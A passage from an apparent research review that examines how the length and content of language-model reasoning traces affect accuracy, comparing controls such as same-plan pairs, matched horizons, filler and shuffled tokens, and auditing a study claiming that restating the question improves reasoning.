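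where 0.25 is the variance of a variable that is 1 in half the traces and 0 in the rest. Over 200 tokens, that comes to 10 points. Subtracting the trend therefore cuts the apparent benefit of checking from 20 points to 10, even though length itself did nothing. If length varied only because of the checks, the benefit would disappear completely.

Length may only reflect a confounder such as difficulty, or it may be a mediator, meaning that the reasoning improves the outcome through the extra tokens. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment cannot distinguish these cases and that doing so would require changing the length directly. Because they fitted each line across all three prompts, the adjustment could remove a real difference between prompts whenever the prompts also differed in length. The Instruct model's fall from 2.17 to 0.29 on StrategyQA could be the removal of an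 artefact or the loss of a real signal.

Putting the feature and the length into the same regression is safer than subtracting the length trend first. In the example, the joint regression would recover the check's full 20-point effect, provided length varied enough independently of the check. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares the content of right and wrong traces using a joint regression with terms for log length, the model and the question. On one set of tasks, H-ARC, wrong traces had 0.435 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than right ones, with a standard error of 0.128. On another set, the estimate was 0.817 with a standard error of 0.834, too imprecise to establish a difference.

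Vashurin and colleagues try to put the real effect back. Their correction subtracts the length trend from an uncertainty score $u$ and then, for tasks where quality depends on length, restores a trend fitted to the quality of the outputs:

$$u'=u-(\hat\alpha n+\hat\beta)-(\hat\delta n+\hat\gamma).$$

The last bracketed term is the quality predicted from length, and it has a minus sign because better outputs should have lower uncertainty. The method uses only the first subtraction for translation, but both subtractions for summaries and arithmetic.

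The second step needs graded outputs. As written, it combines an uncertainty score with an accuracy between 0 and 1, so the step's influence depends on the units of the score. The larger problem for judging reasoning is that the quality trend is measured across different questions. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that longer arithmetic solutions are less accurate because harder problems need more steps. Restoring that trend helps predict which answers are wrong, but it would penalise the longer of two solutions to the same problem for no good reason.

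Comparing traces of the same question controls for question difficulty, but the traces can still differ in what went wrong. Feng and colleagues found that the share of a trace's steps belonging to failed attempts predicted correctness better than the trace's length did. A failed attempt makes a trace longer and may also make the final answer worse, so longer traces could be less accurate without length being the cause. To test this, an evaluator needs traces that take the same approach at different lengths.

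### Pairs that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, built such pairs by sampling each of 25 models many times on the same question. They paired a shorter trace with one from the same model that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched, using traces with the numbers masked. For GSM8K, they first required the two traces to perform the same arithmetic operations in the same structure. They used all 25 models on MATH500, with roughly 300 to 440 pairs per model, and about 13 of them on GSM8K.

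In the raw data, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 for Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on. When traces were compared in pairs that followed the same plan, the longer traces of 13 independently trained reasoning models were only half a percentage point less accurate on MATH500. Wang and Reid conclude that the apparent penalty for length was a confound. This is probably right, but a correlation coefficient can't be compared directly with a difference in accuracy. The pairs also hold both the question and the plan fixed, so comparing them with pairs that had the same question but different plans would show how much each contributes.

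They also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the plans again. It examined all the pairs in which only one trace was correct, which are the only ones that can move the estimate, and a sample of the rest. These are the differences in accuracy on MATH500, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
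| Independently trained reasoners | −0.5 (−1.0 to −0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without long reasoning | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The DeepSeek distilled models are an exception, since their longer traces did better. The 8-billion-parameter version also gained 4.6 points on GSM8K. Other models built from the same base, teacher and recipe showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to these particular released weights. Models without long reasoning gained from length on GSM8K, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.6 for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking switched off. On MATH500, changing the judge turned a negligible gain for these models into a significant loss, although Wang and Reid write that the change only sharpened the split between families.

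A labeller that couldn't see which trace was correct tagged the extra text in the longer trace of each pair. Elaboration and restatement did not distinguish pairs where only the longer trace was right from pairs where only the shorter one was. This held for a second labeller too, and for every family of models. Checking did distinguish them, both in the DeepSeek models and in the independently trained reasoners. Two word-count analyses that used no language model were consistent with these results.

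For the independently trained reasoners, wins and losses were almost equally common. If checks appear more often in the wins, pairs with a check must win more often than they lose, and the reverse must hold for the other pairs. The average of about zero can therefore hide a benefit from checking and harm from other additions. But nobody assigned the checks at random, and a model may be more likely to check its work when an attempt is already going well.

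Matching on the plan can also remove a real benefit of length, because it excludes traces in which a model uses the extra room to abandon a bad plan for a better one. So the result shows that writing out the *same* approach at greater length rarely helps, not that stopping early is harmless.

### Stopping both runs at the same point

An evaluator can also let two runs take different approaches and compare them after the same number of tokens. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, call that point a matched reasoning horizon. They tested whether instructions and settings that shorten reasoning also improve it or only make the model stop sooner. They ran each question under two conditions and compared the answers at the same horizon. If a run hadn't finished by then, they forced it to answer.

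For Qwen3-14B, a prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concision shortened the traces by 12–17%. At the same token count, it changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. Another instruction, which asked for concise reasoning and an early usable answer, raised MMLU-Pro accuracy after 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, partly because more runs had finished. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points in the 2,476 of 4,000 pairs where neither run had finished, so the instruction seems to have improved some of the unfinished reasoning too.

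The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. Carlon and colleagues compared a finished low- or medium-effort run with a high-effort run of the same question at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. But the comparison was made at the length where the lower-effort run finished, when the high-effort run was usually still incomplete, so the gap doesn't show that lower effort produces better reasoning per token.

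At a fixed horizon of 512 tokens, pairs where only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead. Pairs where both were unfinished contributed −1.0 to +3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences within those pairs was statistically clear. Most of the lead at this horizon therefore came from finishing earlier.

Matching the horizon removes differences in how much the models have written, but not differences in when they stop. Including only unfinished runs removes those too, but it changes which questions are compared. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's GPQA Diamond runs were unfinished, and these are likely to be on unusually hard questions.

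The finished lower-effort runs were more accurate, but the high-effort runs had the better average log-probability for the correct answer in all eight comparisons. A finished run puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so when that answer is wrong, the correct one gets almost none. Between 20.9% and 36.0% of the finished lower-effort runs gave the correct option a probability below 0.0001, compared with 0.2–11.7% of the high-effort runs. Each such case carries a penalty of at least 9.2 nats, enough to outweigh many correct answers. On a squared-error score, which limits the penalty for any one answer, the lower-effort runs did better in seven of the eight comparisons.

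### Rewriting the same reasoning

Rewriting traces gives an evaluator more control over their length than using them as the model produced them. In a second experiment, Wang and Reid took traces from four models on eight benchmarks and had language models write a concise and a verbose version of each. They replaced the numbers with placeholders so that the model couldn't copy a result, then asked it to complete "The answer is". They were following up an earlier finding that longer worked examples in a prompt improve accuracy.

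Wang and Reid used two validators to confirm that a rewrite preserved the reasoning. Under one of them, a language-model judge, the verbose versions typically gained 1 to 4 points on arithmetic. Wang and Reid report that verbosity helped in 25 of 32 combinations of benchmark and model under at least one validator. That criterion is generous because the 20 combinations that allowed both validators had two chances to pass. If gains and losses were equally likely, we would expect between 16 and 21 of the 32 to pass, depending on how closely the validators agreed. Under the judge alone, verbosity helped in 20 of the 32.

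The two validators were biased in opposite directions. The algorithm, which compared the structure of the calculations and worked only on arithmetic and algebra, rejected verbose rewrites too often. It accepted 28.8% of the concise GSM8K rewrites by a shared model and 12.9% of the verbose ones. The language-model judge accepted verbose rewrites more often than concise ones, by 2 to 34 points. The algorithm's estimates of the benefit were three to four times as large as the judge's, and in five combinations the algorithm's estimate was a gain while the judge's was zero or a loss. For one model on GSM8K, the algorithm's estimate was +2.1 points and the judge's was −1.9.

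Each validator determines which rewrites enter the comparison, so it can bias the result. If only the clearest verbose rewrites pass, they may beat the concise ones simply because of that selection. The algorithm meant to hold content fixed also used the ratio of token counts as an input, so it was partly measuring length. When Wang and Reid kept only the rewrites that both validators accepted, the typical effect shrank by about half.

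The gain from verbosity also depended on which model did the rewriting. With OLMo-2-7B on GSM8K, it was 0.6 points when the model rewrote its own traces and 4.1 when the stronger Qwen3-32B rewrote them. But Qwen3-32B's verbose rewrites were also 17–45% longer at the median, depending on the benchmark.

Wang and Reid then replaced every number with the same placeholder and found that the benefit of verbosity grew to about 3.2 times its size at the median. They take this as evidence that the prose matters more than the token count. It is good evidence that words carry information, but with the numbers hidden, the concise and verbose solutions no longer have equal content. A concise solution can be reduced to little more than a plus sign, a minus sign and a multiplication sign, while the verbose one still describes someone buying toys, giving some away and doubling the rest. Wang and Reid also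 hid numbers in the main experiment, so the same problem may explain some of its smaller gains.

### Padding with filler

Filler tests the token count more directly. Wang and Reid used reference solutions to GSM8K problems, rewritten at several lengths, and padded the shortest version with fluent text that contained no reasoning. They describe the padding as matching the longest version, but the padded text averaged about 119 words, far from that version's 285 and much closer to a 139-word version. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 139-word solutions. The differences are in percentage points:

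| Model | Padded minus concise | 139-word reasoning minus padded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Reasoning beat filler in every model, and all six differences were statistically significant. Wang and Reid's claim that filler recovered none of the benefit is slightly too strong. Mistral-7B gained a significant 4.9 points from filler, though this was only about a sixth of what the 139-word reasoning added.

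Adding words about the problem didn't always help. On StrategyQA, the longest version did worse than the concise one for two of four models. Wang and Reid compressed models' own 300-word traces to about 27 words but kept the calculations, and detected no loss of accuracy.

Other kinds of filler can have a larger effect. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) inserted meaningless tokens between a question and its answer. On problems that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The same filler didn't help when it came before the question, presumably because the model can't start working on a question it hasn't read. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Many improved on arithmetic or multiplication,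 but GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either.

Filler can therefore affect a model's result on its own. Subtracting the result with filler removes any benefit the model gets from using the extra positions for computation, and leaves the contribution of the words. Some models may get little or no such benefit, so it is important to test the filler on the model under study and to put it in the same place as the reasoning it replaces.

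### Random, borrowed and shuffled traces

Ballon and colleagues replaced the whole trace instead of padding it. Besides each partial trace, cut at every tenth of its length, they tested three replacements with exactly the same number of tokens:

- **Random tokens** from the vocabulary keep only the length.
- **Another question's trace**, cut to the same length, also keeps the style of real reasoning.
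- **The trace's own tokens in random order** keep the vocabulary but destroy the sentences.

They tested five models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. With no trace, accuracy ranged from 30.8% to 50.4%. These are the results at full length:

| Inserted text | Accuracy | Change from no trace, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 49.0–79.4% | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | 34.5–49.6% | −3.9 to +4.2 |
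| Another question's trace | 24.1–39.3% | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Shuffled tokens | 35.9–57.2% | +0.3 to +10.8 |

The original trace outperformed every replacement for every model on both benchmarks, even for Qwen3-8B, where the formatting problem described earlier lowered full-trace accuracy. Carlon and colleagues repeated the three controls with two of the models on GPQA Diamond, and the original traces again outperformed the replacements.

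How much of the gain we credit to content depends on the control. For gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro, the original trace beat shuffled tokens by 21.6 points, random tokens by 33.1 and another question's trace by 50.5. The largest figure is probably an overestimate, because a borrowed trace can support the answer letter that was right for its own question, and a model that follows it will do worse than with no trace. The smallest figure may be an underestimate, because shuffling keeps any answer letter that the trace repeats. If a trace mentions D a dozen times, the model may pick D without using any of the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond, shuffled tokens kept 9.3 points of the original trace's 23.6-point gain.

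Confidence was a poor guide to whether the original reasoning was working. As the models were given more of their traces, they assigned more probability to their chosen answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Before they had the full trace, the models were more confident when they were right, by 5–15 points on GPQA Diamond and 10–30 on MMLU-Pro. For most models, this gap nearly closed with the full trace. The full trace also changed 7–11% of the GPQA Diamond answers from right to wrong.

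### Text the model would not have written

Inserted text can affect a model simply by being strange, and a page of random tokens is unlike almost anything in the model's training data. If the noise lowers the score by five points and the extra computation raises it by five, an evaluator would see no net change and could wrongly conclude that length does nothing. Ballon and colleagues' random-token result therefore shows that length alone can't produce the gains from real traces, but not that length has no effect. This is a practical concern because dots and counting did help in other experiments.

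Even fluent rewrites can have low probability under the model. Wang and Reid tested 335 verbose rewrites with speculative decoding, in which one model proposes tokens and another accepts or rejects them according to its own probabilities. The second model rejected the first token of every rewrite, even when both models had the same weights and differed only in their prompts. Because the test stops at the first rejection, it shows that the rewrites began unexpectedly but not whether the rest was also unusual.

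Natural pairs avoid this problem, which is the main reason to trust Wang and Reid's same-plan result more than their rewriting experiment. But an evaluator who uses natural pairs can't choose what the extra tokens contain. Replacement lets the evaluator choose but makes the text less natural, so it makes sense to try more than one kind of filler and look for a result that holds across them.

The choice of filler is probably even more important for likelihood scores, because odd context can directly lower the probability of ordinary text. In an invented example, suppose a suffix averages −0.35 nats per token after the original passage, −0.45 after deleting it, −0.42 after fluent filler and −0.60 after random tokens. The passage appears to improve the suffix's score by 0.10 nats per token compared with deletion, 0.07 compared with fluent filler and 0.25 compared with random tokens. Using random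 tokens to control for length could therefore more than double the apparent value of the reasoning.

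## Auditing a published claim: does restating the question help?

Reasoning models often begin a trace by repeating the question, as in "Okay, the problem is asking how much John earns in a week." Hao and colleagues (ICLR 2026, revised November 2026) call this opening an echo and argue that it improves the reasoning that follows. Their evidence includes likelihoods, attention measurements, an intervention on failed traces and a fine-tuning experiment. The likelihoods give the claim almost no support. The experiments provide stronger evidence, but none compares a restatement with neutral text of the same length.

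### Finding where a restatement ends

Hao and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect whether a trace opens by restating the question, given the question and the trace's first 32 words. GPT-4.1 labelled the training examples, and a manual review of 200 labels confirmed more than 96% of them. The classifier labelled about 91% of new examples correctly. That is accurate enough to tell whether a trace opens with a restatement, but the likelihood analysis also requires knowing where the restatement ends.

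They marked a restatement as beginning when the classifier's probability reached 0.6 and ending when it dropped below 0.15. The low ending threshold could make the removed passage too long. In the fine-tuning experiment, they instead asked a language model to choose which words to delete, explaining that the classifier is a detector "rather than a span localizer".

The removed passages also seem too long to be only restatements. They averaged 219 tokens, and most were between 200 and 240. In the fine-tuning data, which uses the same kind of grade-school problem, a restatement added only 39 tokens on average. Different models wrote the two sets of traces, but a more than fivefold difference is hard to explain by style alone. The classifier probably removed some of the early reasoning along with the restatement, in which case the likelihood results are partly about the first steps of the solution.

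### The cost of forbidding restatements

The theoretical part of the study considers a hypothetical ban on restatements, enforced by rejection sampling. The model writes complete traces, and we discard them until we get one without a restatement. If the model omits the restatement with probability $Z$, this takes $1/Z$ attempts on average. The log-likelihood of each allowed trace rises by $-\log Z$, because its probability is divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities of all allowed traces sum to 1.

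Hao and colleagues then define the Echo Likelihood Gap as a practical stand-in for this cost. It is the per-token log-likelihood of the full trace minus that of the trace with its opening deleted, which is the whole-trace gap discussed earlier under suffix control.

The two quantities are very different in size. In their main data, 334 of 1,319 traces had no detected restatement. If we treat that share as $Z$ for every question, rejection sampling needs about four attempts and changes the log-likelihood by 1.4 nats for the *whole trace*. The Echo Likelihood Gap is about 2.5 nats *per token*, or 500 nats for a 200-token remainder. (The 1.4 and 500 are calculations from the published figures, as are the other estimates below that the text marks as calculated.)

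Deletion and rejection give different results because they produce different texts. Rejection keeps only traces that the model wrote without a restatement, so they begin naturally. Deleting a trace's first 219 tokens may leave it starting halfway through a calculation, where the model would almost never start. The shortened trace's low likelihood mostly reflects that awkward start and the missing context, rather than how much the model would lose by skipping the restatement.

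### What the likelihood gap shows

The main likelihood results come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Hao and colleagues report the whole-trace gap and the suffix-only gap. The last row below is the prefix term, calculated by subtracting the second row from the first.

| Nats per token | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trace gap | 2.5231 | 2.4421 | +0.0810 |
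| Suffix-only gap | 1.1449 | 1.2938 | −0.1489 |
| Prefix term | 1.3782 | 1.1483 | +0.2299 |

The study emphasises a link between restatement and accuracy: the whole-trace gap is larger for correct traces. But this link comes entirely from the prefix term. The suffix-only gap, which excludes the opening's own likelihood, is larger for wrong traces.

The prefix term is 20% larger for correct traces, and a difference in trace length could account for all of that. The term equals the opening's share of the trace multiplied by its advantage in predictability. If openings were equally long and equally predictable in both groups, correct traces would need to be only about 17% shorter to produce the difference. Correct traces are often shorter, as earlier sections showed.

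Hao and colleagues attribute the larger suffix-only gap in wrong traces to "confirmation bias", in which the opening makes the model more committed to a mistaken line of reasoning. This could well be true, since a false opening can make a wrong solution more probable, as in the example of the circle whose radius the model gets wrong. But if a large gap can mean that the model is more committed to a mistake, it is not evidence that restatement helps.

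The positive result is also small, with a whole-trace difference of 0.081, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. An unadjusted test on the 819 correct and 500 wrong traces gives a p-value of about 0.06. If the comparison included only the 985 traces with a detected restatement, the p-value would be about 0.11.

The study's own regression gives a somewhat stronger result. It predicts correctness from the Echo Likelihood Gap and the length of the removed text. The coefficient on the gap is 0.24 (p = 0.022), so each additional nat per token multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.27. An increase of one standard deviation would raise accuracy from 62% to about 66%. But this coefficient is for the whole-trace gap, so it has the same problem as the comparison of averages. A regression on the suffix-only gap and the total length of the trace would be more relevant.

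### Length control and some numbers that don't fit

Hao and colleagues write that their likelihood analyses control for length and suffix, and that the benefits of restatement therefore "go beyond verbosity". In the first version of the paper, the supporting figure groups traces by the number of tokens removed, using bins of 0, 1–5, 6–10, 11–20 and 21 or more. Most removals are 200–240 tokens long, so nearly every trace with a restatement falls into the last bin. Comparing correct and wrong traces within that bin is almost the same as comparing them without any control.

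The regression includes the length of the removed text as a number, which is better than these bins. But the total length of the trace matters more here, because it determines what share of the trace the opening takes up. Two traces can each lose 220 tokens even if one is 400 tokens long and the other 1,200.

According to an appendix, once lengths match, any remaining difference in the gap must come from a difference in the likelihood of the trimmed traces. This holds only if correct and wrong full traces of the same length have the same average likelihood. Matching on length does not ensure this, and methods that choose between answers by likelihood depend on those averages being different.

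Several of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile:

- **The traces without a restatement.** If nothing was removed from 334 traces, their gap should be zero. Including that many zeros would force the standard deviation of the whole-trace gap to at least 1.4, but the reported values are around 0.8. Either the table leaves those traces out or the classifier removed text from them anyway.
- **The regression.** At the average gap and removed length, its coefficients predict that 72% of answers are correct. The actual figure is 62%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the prediction is still 67% with the length term set to zero.
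- **The likelihood of the suffix.** The prefix term is also the difference between the mean of the whole trace and the mean of the suffix in context. Because the first can't exceed zero, the second must be −1.38 or lower for correct traces, which is a perplexity of at least 4. That is surprisingly high for a model scoring its own fluent reasoning.

These problems suggest that the traces were not cut or scored quite as the paper describes, though none of them shows that the conclusion is false. Even the suffix-only result may therefore change when someone recomputes it, which should be possible because Hao and colleagues have released their code.

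A simpler comparison ignores likelihood. Traces with a detected restatement were correct 63.8% of the time, and those without were correct 57.2% of the time. The 6.6-point difference has a calculated p-value of about 0.03. However, nobody controlled when the model restated the question, and it may do so more often on some kinds of problem. Each question appears in only one of the two groups, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the restatement from that of the question.

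### Sending the model back to the question

The reinsertion experiment is the most useful part of the study because it changes the text directly. Hao and colleagues started with failed GSM8K solutions that contained no restatement and kept the first half of each. The model continued directly from there in one branch, and in the other it continued after the added phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". Both branches used the same decoding settings and random seeds.

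| How the solution continued | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base, answering without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.85% | 21.34% | 10.56% |
| After the phrase | 26.22% | 29.27% | 10.56% |

The paper gives no sample size for the table. The smallest number of traces that fits all four percentages for the two reasoning models is 164, which would mean 26 and 43 correct answers for the first model and 35 and 48 for the second. If 164 is correct, a test that treats the branches as independent gives p-values of 0.02 and 0.10. A paired test could be more sensitive, but it would need the result for each question.

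The experiment lacks a third branch with a neutral phrase, such as "now I need to continue with the next part:". Any interruption might help a model abandon a failing line of reasoning, especially when both branches begin with reasoning that has already led to a wrong answer. Continuing directly may repeat the mistake, while almost any new phrase changes what the model writes next. The base model's result does not settle this, because a model that isn't reasoning has little to correct. Hao and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why the phrase didn't help the base model.

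The inserted phrase also differs from a restatement at the start of a trace. It prompts the model to reread or repeat the question midway through, when there is already an attempt to check, but does not contain the question itself. In the printed example, the model returns to the original quantities. The improvement may therefore come from checking, which also distinguished the successful longer traces in Wang and Reid's same-plan pairs.

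Finally, testing only failed traces hides any harm to successful ones. Qwen3-8B gets about 87.5% of GSM8K right before fine-tuning. Correcting an additional 7.9% of its failures would raise overall accuracy by about one point, but that gain would vanish if the phrase also made 1.1% of its correct solutions wrong. So this experiment can't show whether adding the phrase to every trace would be worthwhile.

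### Training with and without restatements

The fine-tuning experiment tests restatement at the start of the trace. Hao and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to write solutions to the GSM8K training problems and kept those with the right answer. They then had the same model make two versions of the data, one with a restatement added wherever the classifier found none, and one with any restatement the classifier found deleted. They discarded examples whose answer changed during editing, and trained three models on each version with the same settings and number of steps.

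Each cell in the table gives the accuracy after training with restatements, then the accuracy after training without them. The GSM8K scores use strict matching.

| Model | GSM8K | MathQA | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.2% / 90.8% | 58.8% / 47.0% | 10.0% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% / 90.3% | 53.7% / 51.8% | 6.1% / 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.2% / 80.5% | 34.8% / 31.4% | 3.0% / 0.76% |

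The two Qwen models gained 3.4 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, more than we would expect from chance in which test questions were chosen. This comparison doesn't account for differences between training runs, which can also be a few points.

After training with restatements, the distilled Llama model scored 2.3 points lower on GSM8K. With a more flexible method of extracting its answers, the loss became a gain of 0.2 points. Hao and colleagues describe this model's results as consistent improvements, which is true of MathQA and Hendrycks-MATH but not of GSM8K, the dataset it trained on.

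The Hendrycks-MATH results deserve little weight. The distilled Llama model scored 0.38% on the benchmark before this fine-tuning, but in another of the study's experiments it solved well over half of MATH500, whose problems come from the same source. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program failed to recognise most of the model's answers. If so, Qwen3-8B-Base's increase from 1.8% to 10.0% may mean only that more of its answers were in the expected format.

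Length is another uncontrolled difference. Traces with restatements averaged 175 tokens and those without averaged 136. With an equal number of training steps, the models given restatements therefore trained on about 29% more text. A third dataset with 39 tokens of neutral introduction would show how much this mattered.

The prompt for adding restatements may also have introduced another difference between the two datasets. Hao and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b to repeat the question or parts of it "multiple times throughout your reasoning process", for example to confirm details after a few steps of calculation. In the same prompt, they instructed it to add an opening line and continue the original reasoning. The small increase in length suggests that it usually added little beyond the opening. But where it followed the first instruction, the edited traces trained the student to check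 its work as well as to restate the question. Hao and colleagues say that the datasets differ only in the initial restatement, and confirming that would require comparing the edited traces.

### What the attention measurements add

In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each token draws on earlier tokens through attention, which assigns them weights that add up to 1. Hao and colleagues found that, in the network's middle layers, tokens in correct traces gave the trace's opening about 2.87 percentage points more weight than tokens in wrong traces did, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. They interpret this as "attention refocusing", meaning that the restatement provides a convenient summary of the problem for later tokens to draw on.

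If restatements produced this pattern, the difference should be smaller in traces that don't contain one. The study's own figures for the last layer show otherwise:

| Weight on the opening | Correct | Wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement detected | 0.1374 | 0.1046 | 0.0328 |
| No restatement detected | 0.1328 | 0.0987 | 0.0341 |

The difference between correct and wrong traces is slightly larger without a restatement, and restatement is associated with an increase of only 0.005 or 0.006. Attention to the opening seems to be about as good a sign of success when the opening doesn't restate the question.

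Trace length is one possible explanation. Suppose the question is 100 tokens long and every token spreads its attention evenly over all the earlier text. In a 400-token trace, tokens after the 64th place an average of 21% of their attention on the first 64 tokens of the trace. In a 600-token trace, the average is 17%. If correct traces are shorter, they will appear to attend more to the opening than incorrect ones, even though the model behaves identically in both.

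The study repeats its measurement with the opening fixed at 32, 64 or 128 tokens, and correct traces lead by 2.19, 2.83 and 1.08 points respectively. This controls for the length of the opening but not the length of the whole trace. The artefact would also increase attention to the question in correct traces, and in the middle layers this attention is indeed 0.66 points higher.

Looking only at the first 32 tokens of each trace removes the effect of its total length. Within those tokens, attention to the trace's opening was significantly higher in correct traces at 10 positions, and attention to the question was higher in wrong traces at 22. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a shift in attention from the question to the model's restatement of it. But the model is usually still writing the restatement at that point, so these positions can't show how later reasoning uses it. Wrong answers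 may also come from longer questions, which would receive more attention because they contain more tokens.

High attention is not necessarily useful, either. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found that deeper layers put up to 32.9% of their attention weight, on average, on the system prompt at the start of the text. It interprets this as an attention sink, a place for weight that isn't needed elsewhere. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) reports that models stay strongly anchored to the prompt even during excessive reflection, so attention to the question can accompany unproductive reasoning too.

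The fine-tuned models add little to this evidence. The difference in attention between correct and wrong traces was 1.90 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, 2.40 after training without restatements and 3.20 after training with them. Hao and colleagues cite this ordering as direct evidence that restatements strengthen refocusing, but they also warn, in the table's caption, against using these figures to rank models.

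### Repeating the whole question partway through

The last experiment, Echoic Prompting, needs no training. After the model has written some reasoning, the evaluator adds a reminder to look back at the question, repeats the question, and lets the model continue. Hao and colleagues compared this with inserting generic words such as "So" and "Hmm", and they report higher accuracy for Echoic Prompting on AIME24 and MATH500 with the same decoding settings and token limits.

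This comparison is closer to a control than the reinsertion experiment, because both methods interrupt the model. But one inserts a word, while the other inserts an instruction and the complete problem statement. The insertions differ in length, wording and whether they mention the task, and any of these differences could affect the result. The AIME24 sample is also tiny. The model always took its most likely next token, so each method had one attempt at each of 30 problems, and a lead of ten percentage points would be three problems.

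### Restating the question before reasoning models

The idea is older than the models in this study. In *EchoPrompt* (2023), Mekala, Razeghi and Singh told models to repeat or rephrase a question before answering it. On GSM8K, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.6% when the model also reasoned step by step. With an older model, code-davinci-002, the prompt "Let's repeat the question and also think step by step" lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 44.6%, but replacing "repeat" with "reiterate" raised it to 51.1%.

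Two of the paper's follow-up tests bear on why restatement might help. Accuracy on GSM8K for code-davinci-002 fell from 63.5% when the worked examples repeated the question once to 59.9% when they repeated it five times, so more tokens alone were not enough to help. It also made almost no difference whether the model repeated the question itself (63.5%) or the prompt already contained the second copy (63.4%). For rephrased questions, the figures were 65.9% and 64.2%. The benefit seems to come from having two versions of the question available rather than from writing one.

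Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, offered an explanation for why repeating a problem can help. Most language models read from left to right, so a token can draw only on the text before it. In a word problem that ends with "How many tennis balls does Roger have?", the model processes the numbers before it reaches the question that makes them relevant. If the problem is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. With step-by-step reasoning, repeating the problem raised GSM8K accuracy from 58.98% to 61.64% for davinci-003 and from 78.77% to 80.59% for ChatGPT. Accuracy was highest with two or three copies and declined with more.

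Other studies have not always reproduced these gains. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* retested re-reading and several other prompting methods on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and could not reliably replicate their reported benefits. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) included a question one, three or five times in reading-comprehension prompts and found no significant effect across five models and three datasets. The largest increase was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer without the passage.

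### A padding control for prompt repetition

The best-controlled evidence concerns repetition in the prompt. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, doubled the entire prompt for seven models, including versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. (They counted a result as significant at p < 0.1.)

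They also ran the control that is missing from the experiments on restatement. They padded the prompt with full stops until it was as long as the doubled version, and told the model to ignore the padding. This did not improve performance, so extra input length doesn't explain the gains, although a row of full stops is unusual text and might itself hurt performance, as noted in the discussion of filler.

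The pattern of gains fits the explanation based on reading order. Gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, so that the model first read the options without knowing what they were for. The request also came after the material in a custom task that asked for the 25th name in a list, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.33% to 97.33%. Reading order may also help explain the null result of Shaier and colleagues. They mostly repeated only the question, and their standard setup placed it after the passage, so the model could already use the whole passage when it first read the question.

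The benefit nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Repeating the question then produced 5 significant gains, 1 significant loss and 22 ties. With a threshold of p < 0.1, we would expect between one and two gains and as many losses by chance, so this is at most a slight advantage. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that models often start their reasoning by repeating the question, which makes a second copy in the prompt redundant.

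That would support the claim about restatement, since it implies that the model's own repetition has the same effect as repeating the prompt. But reasoning could also make both kinds of repetition unnecessary. A model that works through a problem one quantity at a time can consult the question at every step, after having read all of it. Both explanations predict the same result. To tell them apart, someone would have to repeat the prompt for a model that reasons but doesn't restate the question.

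### Why models copy, and when copying hurts

A model may also restate the question because copying is easy, without gaining anything from it. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues studied a failure in which small models return the user's prompt instead of answering it. They took prompts that the models did not normally copy and forced each response to begin with the prompt's first few tokens. With five forced tokens, the models copied at least 40% of the prompt in 8–40% of cases, depending on the model.

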